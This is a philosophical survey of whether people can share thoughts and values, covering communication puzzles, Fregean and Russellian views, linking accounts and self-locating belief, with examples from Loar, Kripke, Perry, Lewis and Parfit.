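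The hearer also faces a problem. Suppose Freda wrongly thinks that arthritis can occur in the thigh, and tells a friend, "My sister believes she has arthritis." Sandgren, in *Private Investigators and Public Speakers*, develops a suggestion by David Lewis that such mistakes affect the belief behind a sentence but not the sentence's meaning in a public language. The friend understands the sentence, but if Freda is comparing her sister's state with her own, he doesn't know what Freda's state is like and will probably imagine the wrong one.

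A defender of Stich could take the sample from competent speakers in general and ignore Freda's peculiarities. That would make a report's truth depend less on who makes it. But the defender would then have to say what competent speakers' states have in common, which was the original question about Ana and Ben. If the sample still comes from the individual reporter, Ana's and Ben's states can each be similar enough to it without being similar enough to each other, since similarity is not transitive.

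### Whether psychology can use such a notion

On Stich's analysis, ordinary reports can attribute the same belief to Einstein, a patient with brain damage and a dog, depending on the speaker's interests. He thought that a science that aims to explain behaviour should classify states by their causes and effects, and concluded that the ordinary notion of belief "has no place in a mature cognitive science". Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) distinguish this from the bolder claim that beliefs do not exist. A science can lack a category for things that exist, as botany does for weeds.

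Stich later became much less certain. He writes that he had expected all serious psychology to turn into theories of computation, and that it had not. Researchers who study biases in judgement, or how children learn to understand other minds, talk about beliefs all the time, and their fields are flourishing. He considers whether such researchers use a different notion of content from the ordinary one. A scientist who models vision, for example, might assign content to a state according to what it tracks in the world. On that notion, Mrs T's visual states would have kept their contents throughout her illness. But he thinks it unlikely that this explains the success of the other fields, and he is puzzled that the ordinary notion, which shifts, does them so little harm.

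Perhaps the experiments fix the context. In a common test of children's understanding, a puppet puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves the marble to a box. The experimenter asks the child where the puppet will look for it. Only the connection between a belief and where someone searches matters in this test, so everyone who scores the answers applies the same standard. Psychologists could still have difficulty comparing this result with one from another experiment, such as a test of what infants or apes expect, because a different kind of similarity may matter there.

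## Thinking of the same thing and thinking the same thought

Suppose two people attribute the same property to the same thing. Russell's theory of propositions implies that they have the same belief. Frege thought that to share a belief, they must also think of the thing in the same way. Conversations are a good test of these views, because people can usually tell when a hearer has misunderstood.

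### The man on the train

In 1976 Brian Loar described two commuters, Smith and Jones, who have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. The same man is now giving an interview on television, and neither of them recognises him. Smith says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television. Jones thinks Smith means the man on the train, and comes to believe that the man on the train is a stockbroker. Jones has misunderstood Smith, even though his new belief is about the man Smith meant and ascribes the right property to him.

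In *Loar's Puzzle, Similarity, and Knowledge of Reference*, Onofri imagines how the conversation might continue. Jones asks whether Smith can tell from what the man reads on the train. Smith replies that he meant the man in the interview and has no idea what the man on the train does for a living, and Jones apologises.

Loar concluded that a way of thinking of the man was an essential part of what Smith was communicating. Many philosophers accept a looser version, which requires the hearer to think of what is being discussed in a way similar enough to the speaker's. Onofri tests that requirement with two stories about a man called Lingens.

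Lingens writes novels under a pen name. An acquaintance who doesn't know this asks him to deliver a note to the novelist, and Lingens agrees. While the acquaintance is writing, Lingens has a bout of amnesia and forgets both the pen name and the favour. He reads the note, which says "You are a great writer", and takes it as a compliment to himself. The note is about Lingens, but he has misunderstood it. In a second story, a hotel guard sees on a security camera that someone is following a guest, and texts the guest "You are in danger". The guest is Lingens. He had glanced at the same blurred screen earlier and decided that the man being followed was somebody else, but he understands the message and leaves at once.

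In both stories, Lingens and the sender think of Lingens in very different ways. They both think of him as the person the message addresses, but that is true of the note as well as the text. So similarity in how they think of him does not explain why only the text succeeds.

Onofri explains this by saying that successful communication requires knowledge. Jones has a true belief about whom Smith means, and may have good reasons for it, since he and Smith had just been discussing the man on the train. But he is right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Frege explained the case of Dr Lauben in a similar way. Leo Peter and Herbert Garner use that name for the same man, but do not know that they do.

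### Two Paderewskis

In 1979 the American philosopher Saul Kripke described a man called Peter, who learns of an accomplished pianist named Paderewski and believes that Paderewski has musical talent. Later, Peter learns of a Polish politician named Paderewski. He doubts that politicians ever have musical talent, so he assumes that this is another man and concludes that this Paderewski has none. The pianist and the politician are the same person. Kripke asked whether Peter believes that Paderewski has musical talent, and gave no definite answer.

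The astronomer who takes Hesperus and Phosphorus for two bodies has two names, but Peter has only one, so we cannot separate his thoughts by the words he would use. Frege's constraint still requires two thoughts, since Peter rationally accepts one and rejects the other.

*A Puzzle about Communication* (Valente and Onofri 2021) adds a second person, Petra, who knows that there is only one Paderewski. After a concert she tells Peter, "Paderewski has musical talent", and he agrees. After a political rally she repeats the sentence, and he disagrees. Both times, Peter correctly identifies the man she means, and not by luck. But if understanding Petra means having the thought she expresses, both of his thoughts are identical to hers, which leads to the same contradiction as the astronomer's conversations with her well-informed colleague.

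Petra formed a single belief about Paderewski's talent and has kept it, which counts against solving the puzzle by saying that she expresses different thoughts on the two occasions. Another proposed solution is that Peter is too confused to understand her. Valente and Onofri answer this with a version that doesn't depend on a name. At a party a man says "I have musical talent", and Peter believes him. A few hours later the same man says it in a speech, but Peter is too far from the stage to recognise him and thinks the speaker is boasting. Peter clearly understands him both times, since otherwise nobody could understand the word "I" from a speaker they had failed to recognise.

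Valente and Onofri conclude that people can communicate without having the same thought. Their argument is strong because, unlike most earlier arguments for this conclusion, it doesn't assume any particular theory of content.

### Crimmins's argument against publicity

Mark Crimmins had gone further in 1992, holding that each belief is a particular that only one thinker can have. Onofri reconstructs his argument using a simplified example. David Hume says "Hume wrote the *Treatise*" and considers the book a masterpiece. A man called Heimson thinks Hume wrote two books known as "the *Treatise*", one a masterpiece and the other an unpopular sceptical work, but there is only one such book. Let b* be Hume's belief, b₁ Heimson's belief about the supposed sceptical work, and b₂ Heimson's belief about the supposed masterpiece.

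1. If b₁ = b*, there is some basis for identifying them.
2. Any basis for identifying b₁ with b* is equally a basis for identifying b₁ with b₂.
3. But b₁ ≠ b₂, because Heimson could rationally accept one and reject the other.
4. So b₁ ≠ b*.
5. If publicity is true, b₁ = b*.
6. So publicity is false.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Hume and Heimson use the same sentence, about the same author and the same book, but all of this is as true of b₂ as of b₁. The argument also applies to people who are not confused. For any description that seems to make one person's belief the same as another's, we can imagine someone with two beliefs that both fit it.

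That reasoning is plausible if the basis has to consist of features that each belief has on its own, such as its words, its reference or the opinions that surround it. But the basis could be a relation between b₁ and b* that those features don't determine. For example, two men could share all the features they have on their own, even though only one of them is Ana's brother. Relational accounts of thought propose that sameness of thought, or whatever takes its place, depends on a relation of this kind.

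### Trading on identity

The philosopher John Campbell described such a relation within one person's reasoning in 1987. In general form, the reasoning is:

a is F.

a is G.

So something is both F and G.

Prosser gives the example of inferring that there is a bright planet from "Hesperus is bright" and "Hesperus is a planet". If the second premise is "Phosphorus is a planet" instead, the conclusion does not follow until the reasoner adds that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

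A very cautious reasoner might want an extra premise even for the original inference, to guarantee that "Hesperus" stands for the same thing in both premises. But if the extra premise contains the name "Hesperus", she can ask whether it stands for the same thing there too, and would need another premise. To reason at all, she has to treat some uses of a name as being about one thing without a premise that says so. Campbell called this trading on identity, and held that it is what we mean when we say that two uses of a name have the same mode of presentation.

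This helps to explain what goes wrong for Jones. He already believes that the man takes his train, so when he accepts Smith's remark, he concludes that a stockbroker takes his train. The conclusion is true, but Smith's remark supports it only with the further premise that the man on television is the man on the train, which Jones doesn't have.

### Coordination, joint practices and shared words

Kit Fine, in *Semantic Relationism* (2007), introduced coordination as a semantic relation in its own right. The *Critical Notice* contrasts coordination with intrinsic semantic properties, such as a name's reference or its Fregean sense, which we can state without mentioning other representations. For Fine, whether two representations are coordinated depends on the whole system they belong to, not on the intrinsic properties of each. He can therefore distinguish the astronomer's two thoughts without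 giving them different Fregean senses.

Coordination is not transitive. Petra's thought about Paderewski can be coordinated with both of Peter's, even though his two thoughts are not coordinated with each other. So coordination can't be identity of thought, which is transitive. But if communication requires only coordination, Peter can understand Petra on both occasions and still have two thoughts.

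Laura Schroeter and François Schroeter apply a similar idea to whole communities. When people hear a familiar word, they normally take it to be about whatever they themselves use it for. These attitudes connect many speakers' uses of "beech" into a joint practice. A speaker's concept depends on her place in that practice, even if her beliefs about beeches differ greatly from other people's. The word refers to whatever best makes sense of the connected uses taken together.

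Laura Schroeter requires that sameness of topic seem obvious and incontrovertible to the speakers, without resting on further evidence. Onofri considers this too demanding for communication. To work out whom a speaker means, a hearer often relies on background information about the speaker's intentions and beliefs. Enough contrary evidence can also show that the two were talking about different people.

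Prosser partly answers this difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of communication. In interpretive communication, the hearer relies on a hypothesis about what the speaker's words mean. If Jones says "Smith is tall" and Brown reasons that Jones uses "Smith" for a certain man, Brown's new belief depends on that hypothesis. If the hypothesis were false and the man happened to be tall anyway, Brown would be right by luck. Transparent communication needs no such hypothesis. Suppose Jones, who knows about trees, says "Beech trees are tall" to Brown, who, like Putnam, can't tell a beech from an elm and defers to others. Brown can't sensibly wonder whether Jones's "beech" refers to beeches, because he has no other way of picking them out. He takes for granted that he and Jones are referring to the same kind of tree. According to Prosser, people share a mode of presentation only when they communicate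 transparently, and shared words usually make this possible.

Two people may use "Smith" for different men without realising it. Prosser treats these as two names that sound alike, so the hearer is mistaken about which word he heard. The account can also cover words like "that". If two people are watching a wasp and one loses sight of it, she can rely on the other to keep track of the insect they have been talking about. Each then lets the other's use of the word guide their own.

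Transparency isn't transitive either. Prosser imagines three people who pronounce "beech" differently. The second recognises the word when either of the others says it, but the first and third don't recognise each other's pronunciation. He compares this with a theory of persons on which, strictly speaking, a person exists only for an instant. On that theory, "I was once a child" is true because an earlier person was a child and is related to me in the right way. In the same way, we can truly say that two people share a mode of presentation even though the relation between their thoughts is not identity. Valente and Onofri question what a theorist gains by calling a relation "sameness" if it is not transitive.

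### Knowing that two thoughts are about one thing

Onofri (2018) tries to preserve identity with a linking account. In its first version, two thoughts are the same just when they are linked, and they are linked when the thinkers know that both thoughts ascribe the same property to the same object. Smith and Jones don't know this, so they don't share a thought.

Onofri's answer to Crimmins depends on whether Hume and Heimson are communicating. If they aren't, publicity doesn't require them to have the same belief, and premise 5 is false. Suppose instead that they are communicating, and that Hume says "Hume wrote the *Treatise*" while holding the book, which Heimson takes for the sceptical work. Each man knows that they are referring to the same book, so a link connects b₁ and b*. Heimson doesn't know that b₂ is about this book, so no link connects b₂ with either of the other beliefs. The link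 is therefore a basis for identifying b₁ with b* but not with b₂, and premise 2 is false.

On this account, a link can outweigh any amount of similarity. Heimson would infer from b₂ that Hume wrote a masterpiece, and Hume would infer the same from b*, but Heimson would not infer this from b₁. In that respect b₂ is more like Hume's belief, even though b₁ is the belief they share.

In Heck's argument against publicity, two people, whom Onofri calls Al and Rose, see a bottle from different sides. Al accepts Rose's statement that it is half-empty. Later he stands where she stood, doesn't realise it is the same bottle, and thinks that this one is not half-empty. If a person's viewpoint determined which thought he has, Al would share Rose's thought only from her position, where he in fact disagrees with what she said. On Onofri's account, Al shares it from his original position, because he and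 Rose were attending to the bottle together and knew that they were.

Everything is identical to itself, so every thought must also be linked to itself. When Lois Lane talks to Clark Kent, she knows that they are both referring to the same person. But she might deny that Superman is referring to that person, because she doesn't know that Clark is Superman. So if she and Clark are thinking the same thought, that thought seems not to be linked to itself. Onofri therefore requires only the kind of knowledge that the conversation calls for, which does not include knowing that Clark is Superman.

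Transitivity is more difficult. Bourdoncle adapts an example of Onofri's in which B knows that Superman is both Clark and Kal-El. A knows him only as Superman and Clark, and C knows him only as Superman and Kal-El. A tells B that Clark can fly, and C tells B that Kal-El can fly. A's thought is then linked to one of B's thoughts, and C's thought is linked to another of B's thoughts. But A and C may never have heard of each other, so no link connects their thoughts.

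Onofri's solution is to count two thoughts as the same if and only if a chain of thoughts connects them, each linked to the next. This relation is transitive, and it lets large communities share a thought even though most of their members never speak to each other.

Bourdoncle shows that such chains violate Frege's constraint. P thinks that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and the city he calls "London" is not, without realising they are the same city. Then three conversations take place.

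- P tells Q in French that Londres is pretty, and Q, who knows that Londres is London, believes him.
- Q tells R in English that London is pretty.
- R tells P in English that London is pretty, and P disagrees.

Let p₁ be the thought that P expresses in French, q and r the thoughts of Q and R, and p₂ the thought that P rejects. Every step in the sequence p₁, q, r, p₂ is a link, so by Onofri's criterion p₁ = p₂. But P is rational, accepts p₁ and rejects p₂, so by Frege's constraint p₁ ≠ p₂. Petra's two conversations with Peter form a shorter chain, from his thought at the concert to hers and then to his thought at the rally.

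To repair the criterion, Bourdoncle counts a chain only if all the thoughts in it that belong to one person are linked for that person. This excludes the chain from p₁ to p₂, because P doesn't know that they concern the same city. However, the shorter chain p₁, q, r still counts, and so does the link from r to p₂. So p₁ is the same as r, and r is the same as p₂, but p₁ is not the same as p₂. The repaired relation is therefore not transitive, and transitivity was the reason for introducing chains.

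Bourdoncle himself worries that the repaired notion may not explain anything. People can converse successfully without meeting the extra condition, so having the same thought in this sense would require more than understanding each other. He also mentions the alternative of making links stricter, which means counting fewer exchanges as successful. Samuel Cumming's version of coordination, for instance, requires a one-to-one match between people's mental symbols. Onofri objects that we could then hardly talk about anyone called John Smith without knowing how many John Smiths the hearer believed in.

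The difficulty seems to extend beyond Onofri's account. If a symmetric and transitive relation connects Petra's thought to each of Peter's two thoughts, it also connects his thoughts to each other. A relational theorist can say that Petra understands Peter on both occasions or insist on strict identity, but it is hard to see how to do both while keeping Frege's constraint. Onofri's later paper with Valente partly abandons the 2018 view for this sort of reason.

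### A condition on the exchange

Two chapters of the collection *Sharing Thoughts* (2025) reconsider what communication requires. François Recanati's tries to extend Frege's constraint beyond one person at one time. Trading on identity looks like a way to do so, but Recanati argues that it too happens in one mind at one time. When someone combines what she sees with what another person tells her, she uses a single composite mode of presentation that draws on both perception and testimony. He therefore proposes new criteria for difference:

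- If someone can believe at one time that a is F, and at a later time that b is not F, without having changed her mind, then a and b are different modes of presentation.
- If one person can believe that a is F, and another that b is not F, without disagreeing, then a and b are different modes of presentation.

The *Critical Notice* objects that this seems circular. Whether two people are disagreeing, rather than talking past each other, appears to depend on whether their thoughts are coordinated. On the Fregean view, coordination depends on whether they use the same mode of presentation, which is what the criterion was supposed to settle. The reviewer suggests giving up the narrow focus on inference, since a hearer who believes what she is told trades on the identity of what she and the speaker refer to without drawing any inference.

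In her chapter, Rachel Goodman questions whether communication requires anything like a shared mode of presentation. She defends the option of a Russellian view, on which speaker and hearer must refer to the same thing and meet what she calls transactional requirements. These are conditions on how the exchange came about, for example that it involved a process that reliably produces thoughts about the same thing. In the stockbroker case, Jones fails such a condition because he would have believed the same about the man on the train even if someone else had been on television. The view therefore explains the case without appealing to Fregean senses.

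Goodman argues that Fregeans need such conditions as well. If sameness of sense is transitive, a chain of people can give two of them the same sense for "Paderewski" even though they refer to the same man only by luck when they talk. Suppose Petra shares a sense with Peter when they discuss the pianist, and with another confused man, Paul, when they discuss the politician. By transitivity, Peter and Paul have the same sense. If Peter says that Paderewski has talent, meaning the pianist, and Paul thinks he means the politician, Paul has the right man by luck, as Jones did.

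So a Fregean has to explain some failures of communication by a difference in sense and others by a defect in the exchange, while a Russellian can explain them all by defects in the exchange. Goodman calls the Fregean view "dialectically unstable" for this reason in the abstract of her chapter, listed on PhilPeople. A Fregean might answer that Petra can't share a sense with both men, since the same reasoning would merge Peter's two thoughts. But he would then have to say which of her apparently successful conversations failed.

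Goodman also asks what purpose coordination between people serves. Within one mind, coordination stops the regress of extra premises. Suppose a hearer believes that a is G and that a is b, and then learns from a speaker that b is F. She can infer that something is both F and G because her own beliefs are coordinated with one another. No regress arises even if none of them is coordinated with the speaker's belief.

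According to the *Critical Notice*, there may be a regress after all if we model the exchange as an inference from the speaker's "b is F" to the hearer's "b is F". If the hearer couldn't trade on identity here, she would need a premise that the speaker's b is her b, then another about the names in that premise, and so on. The reviewer doesn't consider this the strongest argument for a connection between communication and coordination. It also fits poorly with the criticism of Recanati, which relied on the point that a hearer can accept testimony without inference. If there is no inference, there may be no missing premise, and a reliable process may be enough to take the hearer from the words to the belief.

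The reviewer poses a better challenge by asking Russellians for a case of successful communication without coordination. Without such a case, a reliable exchange may still be just one way of bringing coordination about.

Russellians still have to explain why Peter's two beliefs do not make him irrational. Reference alone can't explain this, but a difference within Peter's mind may be enough. Valente and Onofri cite recent work that states psychological laws in terms of reference and of how one person's representations are coordinated, without assuming that different people have the same thought. They argue that belief reports don't require shared thoughts either. For example, if Serena, a tennis coach, claims that any six-year-old can learn to play in ten lessons, someone can tell six-year-old Ann's father that Serena believes Ann can learn in ten lessons. This report can be true even though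 Serena has never heard of Ann.

### Thinkers who never meet

If having the same thought requires a link, people who never interact might not have the same thought, however alike they are. Bourdoncle's two Parisians, who silently affirm in 1886 and in 2020 that 2 + 2 = 4, know nothing of each other's thoughts, so no link connects them. Onofri could say that a chain of teachers and pupils does. But suppose two ancient peoples have never had contact, and an astronomer in each watches the same bright point in the west after sunset and believes that it is bright. Even if the two astronomers reason about it in exactly the same way, no chain connects their thoughts. Yet on this view Hume and Heimson, who understand the *Treatise* very differently, would share a thought after one short conversation.

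To avoid this result, Bourdoncle suggests defining links by what thinkers are disposed to do, so that the astronomers share a thought if they would recognise that they were thinking of the same thing. But whether they would recognise this depends on how they met. They would do so at once if they stood together at dusk and one pointed at the sky, but they might not if they met indoors and compared tables of dates. Allowing them unlimited time doesn't help, because then someone who had seen Venus only at dawn would eventually work it out too, and so would the astronomer with her two names.

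Bourdoncle also suggests treating a link as sufficient but not necessary for having the same thought. This would not explain what the astronomers share, so a theorist would need another explanation, perhaps that their thoughts play similar roles.

On the simpler Russellian view, the two astronomers agree because both ascribe brightness to Venus, and the two Parisians agree because both ascribe the same relation to the same numbers. An observer who sees Venus only at dawn then also agrees with one who sees it only at dusk, though they might deny this if they met. That seems acceptable if they never meet, since their beliefs about the planet are either both right or both wrong, and they have no conversation in which they could misunderstand each other.

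## First-person thoughts and shared values

Frege allowed one exception to his claim that anyone can grasp any thought. In *Der Gedanke*, Dr Lauben says "I was wounded". Frege says that everyone is presented to himself "in a special and primitive way" that is open to nobody else, and that Lauben's thought is probably based on it. If so, only Lauben can grasp that thought. To tell his friends about the wound, he has to use "I" in a sense they can grasp too, perhaps "he who is speaking to you now".

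On this view, Lauben's friends can't believe exactly what he believes about his wound, or deny it. That makes his belief uncomfortably close to the private thoughts Frege had argued against. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, replying to critics in Theoria (2026), thinks readers have made too much of the passage. Frege says only that Lauben probably bases his thought on the special way in which he is presented to himself, and never calls that way a sense. Frege also returns to whether Lauben and his friends express the same thought, and leaves the question open.

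The exception matters because self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is, guide almost everything people do.

### The sugar trail

In a 1979 example, the American philosopher John Perry follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag to tell him he is making a mess. The trail gets thicker with each lap. Finally Perry realises that he is the shopper, stops, and turns the bag in his cart upright.

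It is hard to say what Perry came to believe at that moment. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess. He might have seen himself in a mirror and thought "That man is making a mess". This would have been a true belief about Perry, but he would have gone on walking. Ninan, in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, adds that a description wouldn't capture the new belief either. Perry might suspect that the universe contains an exact duplicate of his surroundings. He would doubt that any description in general terms fits only one person, but he could still be sure that he himself was making a mess.

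### Lewis's proposal

Heimson, who appears in Onofri's example about Hume's *Treatise*, comes from Perry's work, where he is a madman who believes that he is David Hume. In 1979, David Lewis supposed that Heimson's head matches Hume's in every way relevant to belief. Each man believes that he himself is Hume, but only Hume is right. If they believed the same proposition, and propositions were simply true or false, both would be right or both would be wrong. So either they believe different things, or they believe the same thing and it is true for Hume and false for Heimson.

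Lewis chose the second answer. On his account, to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Both men ascribe the property of being Hume to themselves, but only one of them has it. The account also covers ordinary beliefs: someone who believes that snow is white ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where snow is white.

This is a small formal change to Stalnaker's theory of propositions as sets of possible worlds. Lewis replaces each world w with triples ⟨w, t, x⟩, called centred worlds, where x is an individual who exists in w at time t. B(Ana) now contains every centred world that, for all Ana believes, could be her own situation. The set that corresponds to being Hume contains ⟨w, t, Hume⟩ but not ⟨w, t, Heimson⟩.

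Lewis also imagined two gods who know exactly which world they inhabit, and so know every proposition true in it, but neither knows which god he is. On Stalnaker's theory there seems to be nothing left for them to learn, but on Lewis's theory each god's belief set still contains two centred worlds, which have the same world but different individuals. He would learn something by ruling one out.

Ninan points out a weakness in the argument from Heimson. Lewis wants contents to describe states of the head, so he rejects the answer that Hume and Heimson believe different things. But Putnam's two Oscars have matching heads too, and if each thinks "Water contains hydrogen", one may be right and the other wrong. An externalist will say that the Oscars have different beliefs, and can say the same about Hume and Heimson.

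### Agreeing without acting alike

Lewis's contents explain action well. Two people who both ascribe to themselves the property of being on fire will both look for water. But they don't thereby agree about anything, because each has a belief only about himself. Lewis's account has difficulty with communication for the same reason. *Communicating Egocentric Beliefs* (2018) notes that it conflicts with the natural idea that a successful speaker passes a content on to the hearer. If Ana told Ben "I am hungry" and he acquired the content of her belief, he would come to believe that he himself was hungry.

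Ninan argues that the difficulty affects almost any theory on which belief is a relation to a single content, because two plausible principles conflict:

- *Agreement*: two people agree in virtue of a pair of beliefs exactly when the beliefs have the same content. They agree about how they would like things to be exactly when their desires do.
- *Explanation*: if certain beliefs and desires explain why one person does something, another person whose beliefs and desires have the same contents will do it too, other things being equal.

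He tests them with another of Perry's examples. A bear is chasing Ana. She and Ben both believe that it is chasing her and not him, and that it will maul her unless she curls up in a ball. Neither wants her to be mauled. By *Agreement*, their beliefs and desires have the same contents. By *Explanation*, Ben should curl up as well, but he runs for help. He and Ana agree about the situation and differ only in which person in it each believes they are.

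Keeping *Explanation* leads naturally to either Frege's view or Lewis's. Ana thinks "A bear is chasing me". If the content of her belief is to explain what she does, then anyone who believes that content must also think "A bear is chasing me". Suppose Ben could believe it, and the bear is chasing only Ana. His belief would be false and hers true, though they had the same content. So either only Ana can believe it, as Frege seems to have held, or it is true for her and false for him, as Lewis held.

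Perry's own solution distinguishes the content of a belief, which Ana and Ben share, from the guise under which each believes it, which explains what they do. Ninan objects that this makes agreement too easy. Suppose Ana has lost her memory and neither of them knows that she is Ana. She thinks that she is in danger and that Ana is safe, while Ben thinks that she is safe and that Ana is in danger. Each believes, under some guise, that Ana is in danger, so on Perry's account they agree. But if they started talking, they would quickly find that they disagree.

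Ninan also describes an approach, based on work by Robert Stalnaker and Sarah Moss, that gives each belief two contents, one whose truth can vary between people and one whose truth can't. Ana and Ben can then have beliefs about Ana's danger that share the second kind of content. *Shared indexical belief* objects that the old model gave an attractive account of complete agreement about what the world is like, namely believing all the same propositions, and that technical revisions of this general kind don't replace it.

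### Whether anyone else can think an "I" thought

Bermúdez holds that people can share first-person thoughts. If Ana says "I am tired" and Ben answers "You are tired", the two sentences can express the same thought. Bermúdez gives three reasons. Ben can report what Ana said by using "you". He can contradict her with "You are not tired", which seems to deny what she asserted. And he can learn from her that she is tired, which in simple cases seems to mean coming to know what she told him.

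Bermúdez argues that "I" and "you" can have the same sense when used on a particular occasion, though the words differ in general meaning. A competent speaker knows that "I" refers to whoever produces it, and that rule doesn't apply to "you". Bermúdez explains the sense of a particular use as an ability to locate a person as one object among others, with a single path through space and time. Ana uses that ability when she says "I", and Ben can use the same one when he addresses her as "you".

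In *Asymmetries between 'you' and 'I'*, Valente (2025) answers the point about testimony with a case like that of Peter and the man at the party, in which a hearer learns from a speaker without sharing the speaker's thought.

Valente's main objection is the Asymmetry Argument, which uses an idealised pair of people whom he calls confidants. They are ideally rational and know this about each other. They have told each other everything they believe and want, and each has revised his or her attitudes in response. The argument runs as follows:

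1. Ideally rational people with all the same attitudes have the same reasons for action.
2. Some confidants have different reasons for action.
3. If people can share "I" thoughts, then confidants have all the same attitudes.
4. So people can't share "I" thoughts.

Reasons here are the considerations someone acts on. The bear case supports premise 2 if Ana and Ben are confidants. Almost any joint task supports it too. For example, two people who agree that they must change a light bulb may also agree that one has to hold the ladder while the other climbs.

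Bermúdez had suggested in earlier work that whether two actions are the same depends partly on their goals, so Ana and Ben might both count as saving Ana. Valente replies that Ana's and Ben's attitudes would then explain why each tries to save her, but not why Ana curls up while Ben runs.

Another objection is that people's reasons depend on what they can do as well as on their attitudes. If Ana's phone has a signal and Ben's doesn't, only Ana has a reason to call the police. But if Ben's signal returns and neither of them notices, his reasons stay the same. They therefore depend on what he believes he can do, and that belief is one of his attitudes.

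In his reply in Theoria, Bermúdez rejects premise 1 for a different reason. He takes from Aristotle the idea that beliefs and desires can't produce an action until perception ties them to the here and now. Ana sees that the bear is attacking her, and Ben sees that it is attacking Ana. He says that perceptions are private but aren't attitudes like belief, so two people can have all the same attitudes and still act differently.

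I don't think this succeeds. Valente's paper already describes two people in a sensory deprivation chamber who learn by telepathy that something horrible will happen unless one of them counts from 1 to 20 and the other from 20 to 1. If their names are Ana and Ben, both can receive the message "Ana must count up and Ben must count down". Ana counts up because she believes she is Ana, and that belief doesn't seem to come from anything she perceives at that moment. Even in the Aristotle passage that Bermúdez quotes, the thought that leads to action includes "I am that sort of man".

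Prosser had already applied his account of transparent communication to words like "I". In *Sharing Thoughts* he tries to keep the shared thought while admitting the difference in behaviour. The *Critical Notice* reports his view that two people have the same thought when they have cooperated to coordinate their attitudes, but that one of them may entertain it egocentrically and the other non-egocentrically. In the bear case, Ana would entertain the thought egocentrically and Ben non-egocentrically. This amounts to denying premise 3, because people with the same thoughts could still have different attitudes.

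Valente responds to views of this type by asking whether Ben can entertain the thought egocentrically. If he can't, something about belief is private. If he can, it would be irrational for him to do so, because he would then believe that the bear was chasing him, but Ana would be irrational not to entertain it that way. What it is rational to believe, and how, would depend on who one is, even among people who share all their evidence. Valente considers this hardly different from privacy.

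He seems right that the two sides now say much the same about Ana's and Ben's psychology, but they still differ over contradiction. For Prosser and Bermúdez, Ben's "You are not tired" can be a rejection of the same thought that Ana accepts. For Valente, Ben rejects a different thought, so something else, such as a link between the two thoughts, has to explain why Ana and Ben can't both be right.

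The argument also faces a problem, because Valente constructs a parallel version about time. Someone who has seen a film a hundred times always claps when the villain falls. A minute before, she thinks "He will soon fall", and then "He is falling now". She has only kept track of the time, yet she has gained a reason to clap. By the same reasoning, nobody can keep a "now" thought from one moment to the next, even though memory was supposed to be one of the clearest cases of thinking the same thing twice.

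### Cappelen and Dever's doubt

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that none of this shows anything special about the first person. In their version of the supermarket, a shopper is looking for Clark Kent to tell him that he is making a mess, and keeps walking past Superman. When she realises that Superman is Clark Kent, she stops searching and tells Superman to clean up. Her new belief changes her behaviour just as Perry's did, but it isn't about herself. On this view, Perry's example is one more case like that of Hesperus and Phosphorus. Ninan observes that Lewis's worry that there is no possible world in which Heimson is Hume isn't specific to the first person either, since it also arises if Heimson's wife believes that her husband is Hume.

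Ninan accepts this point about the supermarket, but thinks the bear case is different. Cappelen and Dever would explain it by saying that different actions are open to the two hikers. Only Ana can perform the action *that Ana curls up*, so other things are not equal. Ninan replies that there is also the ordinary action of curling up, which both hikers can perform but only Ana does.

He then argues that whenever two people's beliefs amount to agreement but lead to different behaviour, a self-locating belief is involved. Peter and Petra seem to me a counterexample. After the concert they agree that Paderewski has musical talent, but only Petra would think of asking the politician to play at a party. Still, Peter would think of it too if someone told him that the politician and the musician are the same man. Ben, by contrast, already knows everything Ana could tell him, and he still doesn't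 curl up. So Cappelen and Dever are right about the supermarket, but a difference in behaviour that remains when nobody is missing any information does seem to occur only with beliefs about who, where and when one is.

### Two kings who want Milan

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant repeats a remark attributed to Francis I of France, that he wanted what his "brother" Charles wanted, meaning his rival, the emperor Charles V. Both wanted Milan, and they fought several wars over it. Kant was arguing that the desire for happiness can't supply a law for everyone. Everyone has the desire, but each person wants his own happiness, which leads to conflict.

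Francis and Charles resemble Hume and Heimson. In Lewis's terms, their desires have the same content, because each wants to have the property of ruling Milan. But each gets what he wants only if he himself rules it. A French courtier who hopes that Francis will win agrees with Francis about who should have the city, though he doesn't want to rule it himself. So wanting the same property for oneself is neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement.

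### Three senses of sharing a value

Saying that two people share a value can mean that they want the same thing to be true of the world. In Ninan's example, two people both want Elizabeth Warren to run for president. Two neighbours who want the river through their town to be clean also share a value in this sense.

Sharing values can also mean having parallel self-regarding wants, as the two kings do. Two parents who each put their own child first are a more sympathetic example. People often say such parents have the same values, and in a way they do, but one wants Ana's daughter to do well and the other wants Ben's son to do well.

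Sharing a value can also mean using the same evaluative concept. Two voters who argue over whether an inheritance tax is fair may want different laws, but they are asking the same question, and each treats the other's answer as a reason for or against the tax.

Shared goals support cooperation most directly. If either neighbour cleans up a stretch of the river, the other gets some of what they both want. They may still quarrel over who should pay, because each also wants to keep their own money. To cooperate, they also need different self-locating beliefs, because each has to know which part of the work is their own, as with the ladder.

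Parallel wants can make everybody worse off. The British philosopher Derek Parfit described cases in which two parents can each either help their own child or give a greater benefit to the other's. Suppose Ana and Ben must separately choose whether to give their own child 1 unit of benefit or the other's child 2 units. Each cell gives the total for Ana's child, followed by the total for Ben's.

| | Ben helps his own child | Ben helps Ana's child |
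|---|---|---|
| Ana helps her own child | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Ana helps Ben's child | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana's child gets 1 unit more if Ana helps her own child, and the same is true of Ben's child if Ben helps his own. So if both care only about their own child, each helps their own, and each child gets 1 unit. If both want the highest total for the two children, each helps the other's child, and each child gets 2 units.

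Parallel wants don't always lead to conflict. Parents who read to their own children at bedtime are not competing for anything. Ana and Ben could promise to help each other's child, since both prefer 2 to 1. But each would have a reason to break the promise, so they would need trust or a way to enforce it. Some parents also want parents in general to look after their own children. This shared goal gives Ana a reason to help Ben care for his son, which her preference for her daughter doesn't.

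Sharing an evaluative concept doesn't by itself make people cooperate or conflict. A burglar, for example, may agree with his victim that burglary is wrong. But the shared concept gives people something to argue about, and arguing sometimes leads them to a shared goal.

### Moral Twin Earth

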